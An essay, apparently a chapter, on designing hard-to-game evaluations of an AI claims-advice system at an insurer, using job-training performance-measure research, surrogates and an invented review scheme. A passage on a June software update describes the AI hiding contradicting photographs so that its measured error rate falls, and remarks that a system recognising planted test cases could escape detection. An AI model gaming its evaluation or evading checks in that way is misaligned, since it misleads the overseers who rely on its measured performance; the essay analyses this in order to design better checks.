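The case for secrecy is that people can't aim at a measure they don't know about. Bevan and Hood, whom Ederer and colleagues quote, argued for making the assessment of English hospitals less predictable and compared this to an unseen exam. Students who don't know the questions are safest if they study the whole syllabus.

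Known rules are preferable partly because they are fairer. A handler who loses a bonus under a secret rule can't contest the decision, learn from it or check that the board treated her colleagues the same way. A regulator can't easily hold the insurer to account for it either. Secrecy also tends not to last. Manheim notes that people work out what counts by watching who gets rewarded, and that managers judged on the results may reveal the rule. A leak could leave the insurer worse off than publication, because a measure that only a few people can game is less informative than one that everybody games equally.

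A similar argument in computer security goes back to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but relying on secrecy gives false confidence and keeps outsiders from finding flaws. Kerckhoffs's principle still allows for a secret key, and an insurer's sample of files works much like one. The insurer can change the sample every month, but it can't easily replace its method after a leak.

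The insurer should therefore tell everyone what reviewers look for, how many files they read and what depends on the result, but not which files they will read or which cases are planted. The statistician who draws the sample can deposit the list with a third party at the start and publish it once the results are in, so that handlers can check that nobody chose the files afterwards. Researchers usually delay publishing software flaws in a similar way, reporting them privately first and publishing after the developer has had time to fix them.

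Publishing old planted cases means someone has to write new ones. The arrangement also works badly in a small team, where people easily notice an outsider asking for files. It doesn't protect a method that is easy to satisfy without doing good work. If reviewers only check that each file contains a signed note, handlers can put a note in every file without knowing which files are in the sample.

### Measures that need replacing

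The job-training programme also shows that a measure can still be gamed after officials try to repair it. Under the programme's predecessor, centres chose when to close a case, and some kept people on their books for two or three years after last contact. The Department of Labor then required centres to close any case after 90 days without training. Centres responded by closing a case as soon as a trainee found a job and otherwise waiting until the last permitted day. Courty and Marschke calculate that the employment rate would have been 20 per cent lower, on average, if centres had reported it on the day training ended. The centres that manipulated closing dates most also achieved the smallest gains in earnings per trainee. Gaming may have taken effort away from training, or weak centres may have had more need to game.

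In 1990 the department switched to measuring employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. In a telephone survey of centres by Courty and Marschke, nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part said staff had begun to follow trainees through those months. Some centres paid for childcare or transport. Staff also pressed employers to keep trainees until the third month, and did not contact the trainees again after that.

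Courty and Marschke see this as trial and error. The people who design a measure know less about the daily work than the people it covers, so the designers discover loopholes only after someone has used them. Courty and Marschke accept that politics could also explain some changes, but they found no evidence of it in the ones they studied.

An insurer can shorten the process by asking early how people could game a measure. Manheim recommends imagining this before adopting the measure, which he calls "pre-gaming". Software companies go further and pay outsiders to report flaws. The insurer could offer £500 to any handler who shows how to cheat the outside review. One danger is that the insurer will then add a rule against each trick until the rules dictate how handlers do their work.

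The insurer should set the dates for revision in advance, perhaps every two years, so that a manager can't ask for a new measure whenever her scores are bad. Revision makes trends harder to follow, so the insurer should run the old and new measures side by side for a few months. Revision also requires someone to look at how people responded to the old measure. The Chinese medical-device company failed to do this when it halved its quota of AI queries.

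### Fast measures and slow outcomes

Slow outcomes are often harder to game, since few people can keep up a pretence for years, but an organisation that waits for them may end up evaluating an AI model it no longer uses. Suppose an insurer relies on court rulings on contested claims, which take 18 months, and its supplier replaces the model every six months. When the first rulings on version one arrive, claims handlers are already using version four.

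The fast alternative is to use a short-term measure as a stand-in for the long-term one. Statisticians call it a surrogate, and they can combine several into a forecast of the long-term effect. In an invented example, claims that customers dispute within 60 days end up costing £3,000 more than others over two years, and claims with a repeat repair cost £400 more. If AI reduces early disputes by 2 percentage points and repeat repairs by 5 points, the forecast saving per claim is

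0.02 × £3,000 + 0.05 × £400 = £80

The forecast is valid only if AI affects the final cost through disputes and repeat repairs alone, and if each dispute or repeat repair still adds as much to that cost as before. An insurer breaks the second condition if it moves the paragraph about complaints to the back of its letters. Early disputes fall by 2 points, and the formula counts this as a saving of £60 a claim from the AI, even if the same customers complain six months later.

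*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) cites a study of 200 experiments at Netflix in which forecasts from the first 14 days were consistent with results after 63 days in 95 per cent of cases. But only 79 per cent of the launches that the forecasts supported turned out to be right. Amudala's own test used 80 simulated experiments built from public data on advertising and video recommendations. The best early measures led to the right launch decision about 98 per cent of the time, but launching was right in 79 of the 80 experiments, so a company that launched everything would have done just as well.

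Amudala more usefully suggests checking a surrogate separately for different groups of users. The early effect within a group was in the opposite direction to the overall long-term effect 68 per cent of the time in the video data and 13 per cent of the time in the advertising data. An insurer might find that early disputes predict final costs for damaged cars but not for injured passengers, who may be too ill to complain within 60 days.

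A surrogate that is hard to game can still be wrong. Researchers ran a randomised experiment at 16 centres to learn what job training achieved. It took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, compared its results with the programme's quick measures. They grouped trainees by characteristics such as age, education and training centre, and estimated how much the programme had raised each group's earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months. Groups that did well on the quick measures had often gained less. Measures taken three months after trainees left the programme were harder to manipulate than those taken on the day they left, but were usually even worse guides to what trainees had gained.

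Heckman and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Good training can encourage people to study further, which lowers their earnings for a while. The quick measures also counted everyone who had a job, including people who would have found one without training. The estimated gains for each group were imprecise, which would weaken any relationship, but the results of five other studies that made similar comparisons ranged from mixed to strongly negative.

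The insurer can still use court rulings to check its fast measures. If outside reviewers' verdicts on versions one to three agreed with the rulings that came later, the board has some reason to trust their verdicts on version four. It should trust them less if version four makes new kinds of mistakes.

### Whether the cheap measure still tracks the costly one

The insurer also needs to check whether attaching rewards to a measure has distorted it. In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008), Courty and Marschke propose comparing how strongly a measure correlates with the true goal before and after an organisation introduces it. In an earlier version, *A General Test of Gaming* (2004), they treat a fall in the correlation as evidence of gaming, and they find such evidence in a public-sector organisation. In *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, Sloof and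 van Praag apply the test to accounting measures that companies use to set pay.

Suppose that across an insurer's 40 branches, the correlation between dispute rates and the error rates found by outside reviewers is 0.6. The insurer starts paying bonuses for few disputes, and a year later the correlation is 0.2. Chance alone would produce a drop this large less than one time in twenty, but with only 20 branches, the same drop could easily be luck.

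The test can raise a false alarm, because the correlation will also fall without any gaming if bad branches improve until all branches are much alike. It can also miss gaming that shifts every branch's score by the same amount, since that leaves the correlation unchanged. The board should therefore look at the averages too. If disputes halve everywhere while reviewers find as many errors as before, the dispute rate is no longer a useful measure of improvement.

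This works only if the costly measure stays trustworthy. It helps to attach little or no reward to that measure and to collect it for only a small random sample.

### A scheme for one insurer

The following scheme is invented. An insurer has 10,000 difficult motor claims a year. A statistician hired by the board assigns each claim at random after a clerk has registered it, and one in ten goes into a holdout that handlers decide without AI. The scheme then collects three kinds of evidence:

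- **Cost forecasts.** Handlers forecast the repair cost of every claim. If the claim comes with AI advice, they do so once before seeing the advice and once after. A data company stores the forecasts and scores them against the garage's invoice.
- **Outside review.** Independent claims experts re-decide all 1,000 holdout claims and a random 1,000 of the others from the original files, without the AI advice. The board pays them a flat fee, and other experts repeat a fifth of their work.
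- **Planted cases.** A former fraud investigator writes 300 fictitious claims a year. A hundred come with correct AI advice, a hundred come with wrong advice, and a hundred go to the holdout queue without advice.

At most a tenth of the claims director's bonus depends on the error rate that reviewers find across all claims, and none of it depends on the gap between AI-assisted claims and the holdout. The supplier's contract does depend on that gap, which is unavoidable if the board intends to act on what it learns. The insurer publishes these arrangements in advance and releases the list of reviewed files and planted cases after the year ends.

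| Signal | Who records it | Delay | Cheapest way to game it | What would expose the gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between AI-assisted claims and the holdout | The board's statistician, from the reviewers' verdicts | A year | Neglect the holdout claims | Planted cases in the holdout queue, because handlers would start to get more of them wrong |
| Accuracy of cost forecasts | The data company, from garage invoices | One to three months | Send cars to a garage that will bill the forecast amount | Outside review, if experts price the damage from photographs |
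| Errors found by outside review | The independent experts | About six weeks | Leave awkward documents out of the files | Planted cases, because their writer knows which documents each file should contain |
| Errors on planted cases | The former investigator | Days | Recognise the cases and take special care | Outside review, because errors on real claims would stay high |

None of these signals would expose a mistake that the whole industry shares, so the insurer also compares the reviewers' verdicts with court rulings as they arrive, but it doesn't tie any rewards to the rulings.

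### A software update in June

In the first half of the year, reviewers find errors in 25 per cent of holdout claims and 20 per cent of AI-assisted ones, so AI's measured effect is a reduction of 5 percentage points. In June the supplier updates the system to assemble each claim file and leave out documents it rates as irrelevant. Some of the omitted documents are photographs that contradict the system's recommendation.

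Handlers no longer see those photographs, and their true error rate on AI-assisted claims rises to 24 per cent. But the reviewers don't see the photographs either, so they find errors in only 12 per cent of these claims. The error rate on holdout claims is still 25 per cent. AI's measured effect has therefore risen from 5 percentage points to 13, and the supplier asks for a higher fee, although the true effect has fallen to 1 point.

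The cost forecasts are no more accurate than before. This is only weak evidence, because handlers could make better decisions about whom to pay without getting better at pricing repairs. The planted cases give much stronger evidence. In each case that came with wrong advice, the investigator had included a photograph that contradicted the advice. In the 50 such cases before June, every photograph stayed in the file, and handlers caught 30 of the errors. Of the next 50 files, 18 are missing the photograph, and handlers caught only 19 of the errors.

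The statistician now picks 200 of the reviewed claims at random, and the reviewers ask the customers and garages for their own copies of the documents. With the full evidence, they find errors in 48 of the 200, or 24 per cent. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the 12 per cent error rate from the assembled files can't be right. The board throws out the reviews of AI-assisted claims since June, refuses the higher fee and has the supplier reverse the update.

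The supplier may only have wanted to save handlers some reading, and the board can correct the figures without knowing whether it did. But a system that recognised planted cases could have left their photographs in place, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate. The reviewers should therefore routinely get some documents directly from customers.

### Does every measure fail in the end?

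Under Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, every measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The job-training programme seems to support this, since staff adapted to each revision. But an organisation that gave up on measurement for this reason would have to rely on managers to judge an AI system that many of them had chosen, with even less evidence to contradict them.

Manheim argues that badly designed measures are common but that measures don't have to fail. His paper offers arguments and examples but doesn't test one design against another. The job-training record gives him some support. Courty and Marschke think the 90-day rule probably made employment rates more accurate, even though centres learned to exploit it, because it cut the time a centre could hide a failure from years to 90 days. A measure also only has to stay informative until the next revision, as long as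 the organisation notices if it fails sooner.

The objection is much stronger where there is no trustworthy measure to check a quick score against. A company that makes two acquisitions a year has no such measure, so it won't find out when the score has become unreliable. For such cases, Manheim advises dropping the rewards and using the score only to spot problems. Even that limit can be hard to maintain. Britain introduced a phonics check to find children struggling to read, and it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

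### Whether it is worth the money

Heckman and colleagues point out that an expensive system for managing performance may achieve something without justifying its cost. The insurer's scheme would be expensive. Suppose 2,000 reviews cost £80 each, or £160,000 in total, and the repeat reviews, planted cases and administration cost another £90,000. If AI does reduce errors by 5 percentage points, withholding it from 1,000 claims also causes 50 extra errors, which cost £200,000 at £4,000 each.

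The scheme's value depends on what the board would do without it. Suppose the AI system costs £1 million a year. If it works, it prevents 500 errors on 10,000 claims and saves £2 million, a net gain of £1 million. If it has no effect, the insurer loses the £1 million. The board thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the system works, so without better evidence it would keep it.

The system breaks even if it reduces errors by 2.5 points. After a year of reviews, the estimate will fall on the correct side of that line about nine times in ten. The board will then usually cancel a useless system, but it will occasionally cancel a good one. For each later year in which the insurer would otherwise have kept the system, the expected gain is

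0.4 × 0.9 × £1 million − 0.6 × 0.1 × £1 million = £300,000

The expected cost of the first year is £250,000 plus 60 per cent of £200,000, or £370,000. The scheme therefore pays for itself if the insurer would otherwise have kept the system for at least another 15 months. This calculation leaves out the harm errors do to customers and any gaming the scheme deters.

For an insurer with 1,000 difficult claims a year, the objection is right. The sums at stake are a tenth as large, but the same precision still requires 2,000 reviews, twice as many as the difficult claims it handles in a year. It could share one trial with other insurers that use the same AI system. Otherwise, it could have an outsider review 200 randomly chosen files a year. That would cost about £16,000 and measure its error rate to within about 6 points, which is enough to notice a serious decline but not to establish whether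 AI caused it.
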